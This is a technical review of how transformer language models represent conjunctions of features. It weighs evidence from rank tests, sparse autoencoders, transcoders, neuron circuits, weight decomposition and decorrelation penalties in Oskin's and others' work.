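The variance floor penalizes an operand only when it is on for fewer than about 3 tokens in 1,000. An operand that is on for 1 token in 100 has a variance of about 0.01, so it is not penalized. The floor doesn't apply to products, which can be much rarer. For example, if two independent operands are each on for 1 token in 100, their AND is on for 1 in 10,000. In the attention experiments, Oskin found that a further penalty for being on at all turned many conjunctions into constants because they were already so rare.

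### Removing units and restoring patterns

Setting one AND unit's write to zero had a median effect of about zero on the loss. Removing every AND unit in all 12 layers raised the loss by 0.65 nats, which nearly doubles perplexity. Oskin points out that either copies or a distributed code could explain this difference.

He doesn't consider a third possibility, that the model could have thousands of different detectors, each on its own unit and each rarely needed. Divided equally among 18,432 AND units, 0.65 nats is about 0.00004 nats per unit. A French-king detector that reduced the loss by 1 nat whenever it fired, but fired on only one token in 100,000, would change the average loss by 0.00001 nats. Measuring the loss only on tokens where a unit fires would reveal such a detector.

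Oskin measured how many independent patterns the AND units in a layer write, to distinguish copies from a distributed code. For each token, the units' outputs add up to one vector of 768 numbers. A rank-*r* approximation rebuilds each of these vectors by adding the same *r* fixed vectors in amounts that depend on the token. With *r* = 1, every token receives the same vector, scaled by a different amount. Oskin treats each fixed vector and its amounts as an operator that the layer computes.

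He removed the AND units' contribution from one layer, added back a rank-*r* approximation, and measured how much of the resulting increase in loss this reversed. He then repeated the test with larger values of *r*.

| | Layer 0 | Layers 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank needed to restore the loss | 4 (restores 95%) | About 256 |
| Best single unit's correlation with an operator | Above 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
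| Units per operator, by Oskin's count | About 180 | 15 to 40 |

At layer 0, the first layer, a few patterns repaired most of the damage and one unit could stand in for each pattern, as expected if the layer computes a few things many times over. The required rank (the number of patterns needed) rose steadily with depth, which Oskin interprets as a gradual change from copies to a distributed code.

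The paper doesn't explain how units per operator were counted. Dividing a layer's 1,536 AND units by the rank would give 384 at layer 0 and 6 in the deep layers, so the count must follow some other rule.

### The loudest pattern is nearly inert

At every layer, one pattern accounted for 74 to 90 per cent of the variance in the AND units' activity, and a single unit could reproduce it. In the deep layers, this pattern had almost no effect on predictions. Restoring it alone at layer 10 repaired only 3.7 per cent of the damage. Oskin first tried to interpret these units by ranking them according to activation strength, but found only this pattern.

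A large signal can be irrelevant to a prediction. For example, if a write raises the score of every possible next word by the same amount, the probabilities don't change. Much of what a layer writes may also be routine adjustment. In the conventional model that Oskin studied in September, a fixed linear map of a layer's input predicted about three quarters of what the layer added to the running list.

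This result also makes the figure of 256 harder to interpret. The standard way to compute a rank-*r* approximation is to keep the *r* patterns with the most variance. The July paper doesn't specify its method, but it treats the rank-1 approximation and the highest-variance pattern as the same thing, which suggests that it used the standard one. If so, the 256 patterns include every pattern with more variance than the useful ones. If only the patterns ranked 252nd to 256th were useful, the test would still give 256, although five would be enough. Choosing patterns by their effect on the loss would give a fairer count. Without that, part of the rise in rank with depth could come from useful patterns losing variance, with no increase in their number.

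### Newlines on one unit, clause boundaries on many

Oskin also tested features that he could label without the rank approximation. At layer 10, he compared the best single AND unit with the best weighted sum of all the AND units. He measured each by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher value to a random token with the feature than to a random token without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

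| Feature of the token | Best single unit | All AND units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newline | 1.00 | 0.97 | +0.03 |
| Digit | 0.97 | 0.94 | +0.03 |
| Punctuation | 0.86 | 0.91 | −0.05 |
| Start of a word | 0.81 | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| Capitalised word | 0.75 | 0.82 | −0.07 |

Newlines and digits are clearly localised. For capitalised words, neither the best unit nor the weighted sum of all the AND units is reliable, so the small difference between them isn't evidence that the feature sits on one unit. The weighted-sum scores understate what the whole block contains. A weighted sum could copy the best unit, so it should never do worse, yet it does for newlines and digits. The table doesn't show how many other units detect a newline equally well, so there may be copies. All five features are properties of the current token, so testing them reveals little about where the model combines separate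 pieces of information.

The deep operators that Oskin examined looked different. The clearest one responds to clause and sentence boundaries, including "But", "If", "When" and the punctuation around reported speech. It is spread over 21 units, and no single unit reproduces it. Removing it has a small but real effect on the loss. The operator's write does not promote any particular word.

Oskin connects this to a wider gap between detecting and naming. Although 78 per cent of the feed-forward operands were decisive and responsive, only 38.7 per cent of writes matched a nameable category of words when he converted them directly into word scores. Middle layers represent information in different directions from those the model uses for its final output. Training a correction for each layer raised the figure to 65.3 per cent overall, and from 15 to 73 per cent in one layer. About a third of all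 writes matched no nameable category under either method.

That is not surprising for units that pass information to later layers. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), another paper in the series, found that attention in a 12-layer transformer writes at 75 to 96 degrees to the output directions at every depth. Oskin argues that the concepts without names are the ones the model distributes. But a single unit can also write a vector that only later layers use, so the lack of a name doesn't show that a concept is distributed.

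### Why rank does not reveal the arrangement

Copies give a low rank because they rise and fall together. But units that are not copies can also have a low rank, a problem that Oskin's paper does not discuss. If four units detect four different conjunctions and all write the same vector, their total is always a multiple of that vector, so its rank is 1. In the 16-unit network that Adler and colleagues trained, for example, eight ANDs shared a single output, so the hidden layer's contribution to that output had a rank of 1.

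High rank doesn't imply a distributed code either. If each of 256 conjunctions has its own unit and its own independent write, the rank is 256.

| Arrangement | Rank of the total write |
|---|---|
| One AND on one unit | 1 |
| One AND on 100 copies | 1 |
| One AND spread over the four units of the opening example | 1 |
| Four different ANDs, one unit each, with the same write | 1 |
| 256 different ANDs, one unit each, with independent writes | 256 |

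Rank measures how many different things a layer writes, and each of them could be localised, replicated or distributed.

The correlations are better evidence because they compare each operator with single units. An even sum of four independent detectors correlates only 0.5 with each of them, so a correlation above 0.9 rules out that kind of mixture at layer 0 and shows that individual units there track the operators. Comparing the units' input weights would show how many are copies. Because a sigmoid's output doesn't scale with its input, copies of an AND unit should have nearly the same weights for *A* and for *B*, or the same two sets swapped.

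Part of the layer-0 result could also be explained by a constant contribution from the AND units. If they add roughly the same vector on every token, setting them to zero disturbs every later layer, and restoring one fixed vector repairs the damage even though that vector detects nothing. Replacing the units' contribution with its average instead of zero would avoid this problem. Oskin noted in September that the choice of replacement value can matter, citing work by Li and Janson in which it changed the measured effect of the same components by up to a factor of three.

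The correlations in the deep layers are much weaker evidence, because an operator from a rank approximation may not be something the model computes separately. Many different sets of *r* vectors can produce the same approximation. The standard method chooses perpendicular vectors, which can mix units together. For example, if a layer has two independent detectors, one per unit, that vary equally and have writes of equal length 60 degrees apart, the method returns one operator that follows the sum of their activations and another that follows the difference. Each unit has a correlation of 0.71 with the first operator and 0.71 or −0.71 with the second, so no single unit reproduces either operator even though the layer is perfectly localised.

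For an equal mixture of *n* independent units, the correlation is 1/√*n*, which is 0.71 for two units, 0.5 for four and 0.41 for six. Localised detectors could therefore produce the correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 that Oskin found, so those results don't rule them out. The calculation doesn't describe the actual layer, though. The real units can't all be independent and equally weighted, because equal mixtures of 15 to 40 units would give correlations of only about 0.16 to 0.26. The operands in this model are also strongly correlated (0.51 on average, ignoring sign).

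The code for the clause-boundary operator could be local for particular boundary markers and distributed for the general category, as with the letter units in Plaut and McClelland's example. One unit might detect "But", another "If" and a third the comma before a quotation, but no single unit would reproduce the operator.

The paper does not exclude this explanation, but several tests could:

- Label clause boundaries by hand or with a parser, then repeat the comparison that Oskin made for newlines. The labels would not depend on how the rank approximation mixes units.
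- Rotate the operators within the space they share until each uses as few units as possible. If the correlations rose from around 0.5 to nearly 1, the operators had been mixtures of localised detectors.
- Shuffle each unit's activations across tokens, separately for each unit, and repeat the calculation. Shuffling destroys any shared code but keeps the writes, so it would show what correlations the method produces by mixing alone.

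### How much AND the AND units compute

All of these tests assume that an AND unit computes AND. If *B* stays at 0.5, *A* × *B* is half of *A*, and the unit detects a single feature. This happened often in the June model, where products made up a quarter of the feed-forward capacity. *B* averaged 0.48 in layer 0 and almost exactly 0.5 in every later layer that Oskin lists.

An average of 0.5 could also come from an operand that switches between 0 and 1, so he checked how much *B* varied while *A* was on. *B* hardly varied in 221 of the 257 active units in layer 0, or in any of the five active units in layer 6. Fewer than ten units in the whole model met a strict test for using both operands. The clearest one separated function words and punctuation from content words such as "Nintendo".

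The training task seems to determine how much logic such units learn. Oskin trained similar layers to decide whether a string has an odd number of 1s, a task that rewards multiplication. As the network began to solve it, the share of units using both operands rose from under 1 per cent to 48 per cent. During language training, the average value of *A* × *B* in layer 0 fell from 0.195 to 0.087.

The July model may do better, because its penalties push *B* away from 0.5. But Oskin doesn't report how often *B* changes while *A* is on, and he notes that in layers 1, 2 and 4 the products almost never rise above his firing threshold. Zeroing an AND unit removes its response to *A* alone and its GELU part along with any conjunction, so the damage of 0.65 nats mixes the effects of all three. Fixing every *B* at its average and leaving the GELU parts in place would isolate the conjunctions much better.

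Interpreting the 0.65 nats also requires a comparison with the effect of removing other units, which the July paper does not report. In the June model, removing all the products increased the loss by 5.16 nats, but removing an equal number of randomly chosen GELU units increased it by 4.63, so most of the increase was not specific to products.

Another result in the June paper is consistent with copies. Removing one readable unit from layer 0 changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats, but removing the direction associated with its feature from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. Oskin concludes that many units carry the same feature, but different detectors that write along the same direction would also produce this result.

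### One run of a small, unusual model

The July results come from one training run of one small model, and later work suggests that runs can differ a lot. In September, Oskin trained eight conventional models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. Three trained poorly, and all three scored higher on his measure of how well a unit's weights predict what activates it. In two of those three, the representations of different tokens at layer 1 collapsed to about one or two independent directions out of 768. This shows that an early layer can become nearly one-dimensional because training failed, although the measurement is not the same as the rank of the AND units' writes.

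There is no evidence that the July model failed in this way, but it predicted the last word correctly on only 23.2 per cent of LAMBADA passages. That puts it between the five good conventional runs, which scored 24.8 to 27.4 per cent, and the three poor ones, which scored 15.2 to 21.4 per cent. The rank of 4 at layer 0 could therefore be peculiar to this run.

It's also unclear how far the findings apply to ordinary transformers. Oskin thinks conventional models probably organise concepts in a similar way. His September experiments give some support for treating the two designs as comparable, since a GELU unit with a raised threshold performed an installed conjunction about as often as a two-operand unit did. In the same experiments, models with plain sigmoid units, which have one weighted sum each, were just as readable, so the set operations weren't the source of the readability.

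Both uncertainties can be tested. The rank test could be repeated across runs, since all eight runs of a model made entirely of product units succeeded in September with an additional training penalty. The test would also work on GPT-2 Small because it uses only the units' activations and writes.

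## Recovering conjunctions with learned dictionaries

Oskin's rank approximation can mix separate detectors together. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large set of directions, only a few of which are needed to rebuild the activations on any one token. Each direction is called a latent and ideally matches one feature, even if the layer spreads that feature over many units.

### From many units to one latent

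An SAE is a small network trained on one layer's recorded activations. For each latent, its encoder takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and usually applies a ReLU. Its decoder multiplies each latent's value by a fixed vector and adds up the results to reconstruct the activations. Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' values. The decoder's vectors must have a fixed length, here 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the values tiny and the vectors long. TopK SAEs replace the penalty by keeping only the *k* largest latents and setting the rest to zero.

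In the opening example, the distributed layer's activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) for a Danish king, (0, 1, 0, 1) for a French farmer and (1, 1, 0, 0) for a French king. An SAE can give each of these its own latent, including French king, a conjunction that no single unit represents. The French-king latent is 0.71 × (unit 1 + unit 2 − unit 3 − unit 4), which is 1.41 for a French king and 0 otherwise. All three activation vectors have length 1.41, so no dictionary of unit-length vectors can reconstruct them with a lower L1 penalty than this one.

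A learned dictionary should recover the features when the activations are sums of feature directions, few features are active at once, and the features occur independently. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with four latents on four independent, perpendicular features, and it recovered all four. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that an SAE learns incorrect latents if the number of active latents is wrong, even when the features are perpendicular.

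In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while three other designs recovered almost none despite explaining about 67 per cent of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent of all features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones. This suggests that SAEs are more likely to miss conjunctions than their parts, because conjunctions are usually rarer.

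### Conjunctions that only the dictionary computes

An SAE can produce the same three latents from a layer that doesn't combine the two features. This can happen when one unit copies *a* (king), another copies *b* (France), and the SAE has a spare latent.

| *a* | *b* | "King and France" latent | "King" latent | "France" latent | L1 cost | Cost with one latent per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
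| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 2 |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activations exactly, but the composed latent lowers the L1 penalty by 0.59 when both features are present. The SAE's own encoder computes the AND as ReLU(1.41(*a* + *b* − 1)). The other two latents are ReLU(*a* − *b*) and ReLU(*b* − *a*), the same functions as units 3 and 4 of the distributed layer.

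*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "red triangle" latent that replaces separate latents for "red" and "triangle". This is most likely when the two features often occur together, because a dictionary has a limited number of latents and combining features helps most when the pair is common. A composed latent may therefore reflect the training text more than the network.

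In toy experiments with four features in two dimensions, where each input combined one feature from each of two pairs, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly learned the combinations. They did not reliably learn the single features even when the inputs were changed so that three quarters contained only one feature. The experiments with no single-feature inputs are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem, because the combinations describe those activations as well as the original features do.

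Applying the interaction contrast to a conjunction latent's total input before the ReLU can show that the layer itself combined the features. If the layer only stores *a* and *b*, that total is a weighted sum of the two and has a contrast of 0. In the distributed layer, the French-king latent's total has a contrast of 1.41, so the layer must have combined them. A contrast of 0 would not show that the layer kept the features separate, because the encoder could have given weight to units 1 and 2 and none to the units that supply the interaction.

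### Absorption

If *b* never occurs without *a*, the SAE can gain the same sparsity without a spare latent. Chanin and colleagues changed their toy data so that a specific feature, *b*, appeared only when a general feature, *a*, did. The latent for *a* then stopped firing whenever *b* was present, and the latent for *b* reconstructed both features' directions. They call this feature absorption. Someone interpreting the latent for *a* would describe it as "*a* and not *b*", although nothing in the data-generating process computes that conjunction.

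The same thing happened in an SAE for layer 3 of the language model Gemma 2 2B. One latent looked like a detector for words starting with S, but it did not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's vector contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. Zeroing it had no significant effect after Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from its vector.

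"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. The interaction contrast can't detect absorption here because it needs all four combinations of the two features, and no text contains a "short" that doesn't start with S.

### What good scores show

Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder directions stayed at, or close to, their random starting values. These are the results from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

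| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random versions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading concepts from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores therefore aren't enough to show that an SAE has found the model's own features. But a decoder that stays "close to random" can still learn more than one might expect. One version let each decoder direction move up to 37 degrees from its starting direction, to a cosine similarity of 0.8. After moving that far, a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was initially perpendicular to it. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

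*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also get high interpretability scores. It recommends retraining the SAE from a different random start and checking whether a latent reappears. This would expose some arbitrary latents, but a composed latent could reappear in every run because it always lowers the sparsity penalty.

### Roles and fillers

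Some conjunction latents may match real structure in a model. "The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same words, so a plain sum of their word vectors is the same for both. To distinguish them, the model has to represent "actor as subject", which is a conjunction of a word and a role.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe such combinations with tensor products, an older proposal for storing structure in vectors. Each word, or filler, has a vector **f**, and each role has a vector **r**. Binding them multiplies every entry of **f** by every entry of **r**, and the sum of the bindings represents the sentence. If each vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, each binding also has a single 1, in a coordinate reserved for the AND of that word and role. A linear map then turns the sum into the model's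 activations and can spread each binding over many units. With suitable role vectors, a linear readout can recover the filler for any role.

They fitted this formula to six small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. It explained 94 per cent of the variance in the networks' hidden states. When the fitted states replaced the real ones, the output was correct 99.97 per cent of the time. For simple subject-verb-object sentences, the formula explained over 90 per cent of the variance in three text-embedding models and over 60 per cent in three language models. An SAE built directly from the fitted bindings performed about as well as a trained one.

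These results support the idea that the network represents each word-role pair with its own vector and adds these vectors together. They are weaker evidence that it forms each vector by multiplying a word vector by a role vector. If the fitted vectors have enough dimensions, the linear map can assign an arbitrary vector to every word-role pair, so the formula would fit even if the vectors for pairs with the same word or role were unrelated. Zhang and McCoy also chose the roles by hand and used a fixed sentence pattern.

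The formula has no term for a conjunction of two bindings, such as "the actor is the subject and the chef is the object". Any variance from this interaction must be part of the unexplained variance, which is under 10 per cent for the embedding models but could be as much as 40 per cent for the language models.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes what a layer contains, while a transcoder's latents approximate what a feed-forward layer does. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent can write to its own layer and all later ones, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

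An attribution graph shows how the active latents influence each other on one prompt, extending the approach of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). Attention patterns and normalisation are held fixed at their values for that prompt, which makes the path from one latent's output to the next latent's input linear. The edge from latent *s* to latent *t* is *s*'s activation times the weight connecting them, and the edges into *t* add up to its total input. Palit and colleagues traced graphs back from a probe's score instead of the next word, so the same method could identify which latents let a probe read "a king and France".

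For the prompt "36+59=", the graph includes latents that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They receive input from latents for each final digit and promote answers ending in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the latents for either digit, this suppressed the "6 + 9" latents. The answer changed from 95 to 98 when they reversed the latents for 6, and to 91 when they reversed those for 9.

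This shows that both digits matter, but reversing a sign is a poor test for AND. If a latent computes ReLU(*a* + *b*), which is on when either input is present, reversing *a* also turns it off, because 1 + 1 becomes −1 + 1. Setting *a* to zero would leave it on. Recording each latent on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 gives better evidence, because it produces the latent's complete truth table for this task.

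There is also a reason to expect AND-like latents here. A latent's total input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, so its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same value as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A latent that fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also fire for at least one of the other two pairs, neither of which sums to 5. Detecting "the sum is 5" thus takes an intermediate step, which latents for particular pairs of digits can provide.

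### How an additive graph hides an AND

The transcoder's latents use a JumpReLU, which outputs the total input if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose *a* and *b* are both active on a prompt and each contributes 1 to a later latent. That latent computes AND if its threshold is 1.5 and OR if its threshold is 0.5. In both cases it has two incoming edges of 1 and an output of 2, so the attribution graphs for that prompt are identical. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that attribution graphs don't give the functional relationship between nodes. Distinguishing AND from OR here requires looking up the threshold, or setting one input to zero and running the model again.

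Graphs of active latents also omit anything whose inactivity matters, such as units 3 and 4 of the distributed layer on a text about a French king. A "king and not France" latent depends on the absence of France, but the graph has no edge to represent that absence.

Fixing the attention patterns hides another kind of conjunction. Given "Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the word that followed an earlier "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues' graph for this prompt shows edges from "Sally" to the prediction, but not why the model attended to that word.

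The transcoder may also compute its outputs differently from the model, as Olah (2025) illustrates in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. In a Boolean toy model with a known circuit, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that transcoders can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations, which reproduces the behaviour but omits the intermediate steps. For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues' interventions were mostly consistent with their graphs. More generally, the transcoder predicted the effects of a change reasonably well one layer later, but much less well over many layers.

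### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Dictionaries would be less necessary if circuits built from the model's own neurons were equally small. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using Llama 3.1 8B and sentences that require a singular or plural verb. They kept the neurons with the highest attribution scores, set the rest to their average values, and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb.

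A circuit of about 200 feed-forward neurons gave near-perfect results and was about as small as one built from SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had used the feed-forward layer's output, where the coordinates have no special status. Using the activations just after the nonlinearity made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better attribution method removed the remaining difference in size.

Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders beat neurons on every measure they used, but their comparison set weakly active neurons to zero. Arora and colleagues point out that this comparison didn't include ordinary neurons in the same kind of graph. Arora and colleagues' own benchmark mostly depends on one feature, whether the subject is plural, so it doesn't show that neurons represent conjunctions as well as transcoders do.

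A second task, naming the capital of the state containing Dallas, comes closer. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B used a circuit of 257 neurons for this task. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of them and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

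A network can answer "Austin", which is both a capital and in Texas, without a neuron for the AND of those two conditions. If "say a capital" adds 1 to the score of every capital and "Texas" adds 1 to the score of every place in Texas, Austin gets 2, while Sacramento and Dallas get 1. Choosing the highest score therefore selects the answer that meets both conditions.

The attribution method can also hide an AND. Llama's feed-forward neurons multiply two numbers, and the method attributes half of the product to each. When *a* and *b* are both 1, it therefore assigns them contributions of 0.5 and 0.5, the same as if the neuron had averaged them.

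### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the model's weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* expresses each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. A second network estimates which pieces matter on each token. Training keeps the number of pieces that matter small, while requiring the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the others is removed, including combinations chosen to change it as much as possible.

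In the unit ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), one piece can hold both input weights. Its activation is then the sum *a* + *b*, but removing it changes the unit's output only when the conjunction is true. On a text about a Danish king, removal lowers the sum inside the ReLU from 0 to −1, so the output stays 0. On a text about a French king, removal changes the output from 1 to 0. If the layer has four copies of the unit, one piece can hold the input weights of all four, so a single ablation tests them together.

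Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position. In one attention layer, a piece that responds to some forms of verbs like "is" combines with another piece to detect "it" followed by such a verb. An attention score multiplies a number from one position by a number from another, so this is the kind of conjunction that is hidden when attention patterns are held fixed.

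The decomposition is only approximate. When the model used only the pieces judged to matter, its prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which it had first reached after about 12 per cent of its training. An automated search, run for long enough, also found removals that broke the model's output. For the feed-forward layers, the method reached a lower loss than transcoders with the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when both were trained on the same objective. Some pieces also seemed to serve two unrelated computations, depending on whether their input was positive or negative, so even decomposing the weights may not always separate different functions.

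## Training conjunctions onto single units and editing them

The methods so far search for conjunctions after training. A researcher can also change the training so that a conjunction ends up on one unit that is easy to find and edit. Oskin tried this with the July 2026 language model, whose AND units multiply two operands. With one extra training penalty, changing a concept required editing one unit, compared with a median of 562 without it. But the penalty mainly removes copies, and there is little evidence that it also gathers a distributed conjunction onto one unit.

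### A penalty on correlated operands

A detector that serves many purposes is active whenever any of them arises. Oskin's example is a "royalty" feature that contributes to both "king" and "queen" contexts. Reuse of this kind makes activations correlated, and exact copies are perfectly correlated. Oskin therefore added a penalty on correlation to the training loss:

penalty = λ × Σ *R*ᵢⱼ² / (*C*(*C* − 1)), summed over all *i* ≠ *j*

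Here *R*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between operands *i* and *j* (their covariance divided by the square root of the product of their variances) over the tokens in a training batch. *C* is the number of operands in the layer (3,072 in this model), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is λ times the average squared correlation. It equals λ if all the operands are copies of one another, and 0 if no two are correlated.

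| Strength λ | Mean correlation, ignoring sign | Inputs per unit | Readers per concept | Decisive, responsive operands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 2.2 | 20.8 | 78.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 71.2% |
| 0.003 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 7.7 | 70.3% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 63.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 9.4 | 2.7 | 51.6% |
| 1 | 0.016 | 14.9 | 1.4 | 62.2% |

Inputs per unit, or fan-in, is the number of simpler components (tokens, earlier concepts and attention directions) that Oskin needed to reconstruct what a unit responds to. Readers per concept, or fan-out, is the number of later units whose input weights align with the concept's direction. Concepts had up to 1,200 readers without the penalty and at most 46 at its strongest setting.

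The penalty did not lower measured quality. Accuracy on LAMBADA, the last-word prediction test, was 23.2 per cent without the penalty and 23.9 per cent at the strongest setting. With only one run per setting, that difference is too small to mean much.

The weakest penalty removed most of the correlation but made units simpler, with 1.2 inputs each instead of 2.2. Inputs per unit rose only at stronger penalties, when the average correlation was already below 0.1.

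Individual units did not become more legible either. The share of decisive, responsive operands fell from 78.7 to 62.2 per cent, though the operands' values stayed close to 0 or 1 about 90 per cent of the time. Oskin warns that the count is fragile, because many operands vary only slightly more than the cut-off requires, so a small shift can change the count a lot. Even so, the result counts against the idea that decorrelation makes units easier to understand. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) had proposed a similar penalty to give neurons fewer meanings, using low correlation as a stand-in for having a single meaning. Oskin did not measure how many meanings each unit has, so the result cannot refute that proposal, but it does show that legibility can fall when correlation is reduced.

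### One unit or many?

Oskin describes the result in two ways that seem to conflict. In the section on editing, a concept that used to occupy hundreds of units now "lives on a single unit", but in the discussion, the penalty has the effect of "spreading each concept wider".

Part of the conflict disappears once we distinguish the number of inputs to a unit from the number of units that carry a concept. A unit that computes a ten-part AND has ten inputs, but the conjunction is still localised if it can be read from that unit alone. A two-part AND can have 100 copies, each with only two inputs. The rise from 2 to 15 is in inputs per unit, while the fall from 562 to 1 is in the number of units Oskin had to edit.

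That fall is weaker evidence of localisation than it looks. The 562 units fired together, which the penalty discourages, so such groups should shrink regardless of what the remaining units detect. Oskin doesn't explain how he matched concepts between the two models. He also doesn't report repeating the rank test on the new model, or checking whether one unit can now reproduce the clause-boundary operator that was spread over 21 units.

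A penalty on correlation can also reach zero when a conjunction is fully distributed. Suppose *a* and *b* are independent, each present half the time, and three operands hold *a*, *b* and *a* XOR *b*. No two of these are correlated, so the penalty is zero. *a* AND *b* equals (*a* + *b* − (*a* XOR *b*))/2, but no single operand is enough to read it. If the third operand held *a* AND *b* instead, its correlation with each of the other two would be 0.58, and the penalty would be higher. The model's own AND units don't raise the penalty this way because it applies to the operands and not to their products. The penalty therefore discourages copies but does not push a distributed conjunction onto one unit. Oskin says that this would take a different penalty, one that makes a concept compact, and leaves it to future work.

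The penalty did make edits more local. Oskin measured side effects as the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities before and after an edit, at positions where the edited units were not firing. The divergence is 0 when nothing changes. As the edit became stronger, it rose from 0.002 to 0.014 for the groups of units in the original model, but stayed near 0.0001 for single units in the decorrelated model.

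Predictions also became easier to trace to a few components, although most of that change came from the architecture. After "The cat is much bigger", the models predict "than". A conventional model of the same size spreads this prediction over about 1,200 effective contributors, the product-based model over about 31, and the decorrelated version over about 15. Two of the largest contributors in the decorrelated version are feed-forward units that fire on comparative words such as "longer" and "weaker". Other predictions, such as "be" after "They will never", remained spread over hundreds of components.

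### Installing "king" and "France" in one unit

Oskin also wrote a conjunction directly into the weights. He chose one AND unit in layer 6 and replaced the direction that each of its operands reads. For "king", the new direction was the layer's average input over contexts that mention a king, minus its average input over contexts that don't. He computed the direction for "France" the same way.

On new texts, operand *A* responded to kings and operand *B* to France. Their product reached 0.35 when both were present and was 0 when either or both were absent. A product of two sigmoids cannot be exactly 0, so the zeros are presumably rounded. According to Oskin, the peak is low because it is difficult to represent both concepts strongly at a single position in the text.

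These figures cover only the product. The unit's GELU part would still respond to a Danish king unless the edit switched it off. The test also covered only detection, and Oskin does not report any effect on the model's output.

To be useful, a detector would need a vector to write into the model. In a separate test, Oskin inserted a vector for "France", calculated from a difference of averages in the same way, into a middle layer. This moved the model's predictions closer to those it makes when the text mentions France, reducing the KL divergence from 0.77 to 0.45. Inserting the output vector for the word "France" late in the model raised the divergence to between 13 and 30. Oskin did not combine this kind of insertion with the king-and-France detector.

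A threshold unit computes AND from a single weighted sum, and a GELU unit can do nearly the same. Oskin's claim that a conventional GELU unit cannot hold this conjunction is therefore too strong. Oskin argues that the unit has only one weighted sum, so it can add two directions but not require both. The table compares 0.2 × GELU(10(*a* + *b* − 1.5)) with the product of two sigmoids, σ(10(*a* − 0.5)) × σ(10(*b* − 0.5)).

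| *a* (king) | *b* (France) | GELU unit | Product of sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.99 |

The two units agree whenever the inputs are 0 or 1. One unusually strong input can turn on the GELU unit, as it can any threshold unit, but the product unit stays off because each of its two operands has an upper limit. This is the product unit's advantage, and how much it matters depends on how often such strong inputs occur. In Oskin's September experiments, the two kinds of unit did about equally well.

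### Splitting units into sparser ones

Ordinary ReLU units also learn threshold ANDs during training, as in the formula networks that Adler and colleagues trained. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained a network with eight hidden units on an OR of eight four-part ANDs, with 32 different inputs. They found clear threshold-AND units for some of the ANDs but blurred weight patterns for others. The network was right on only 78.7 per cent of test inputs.

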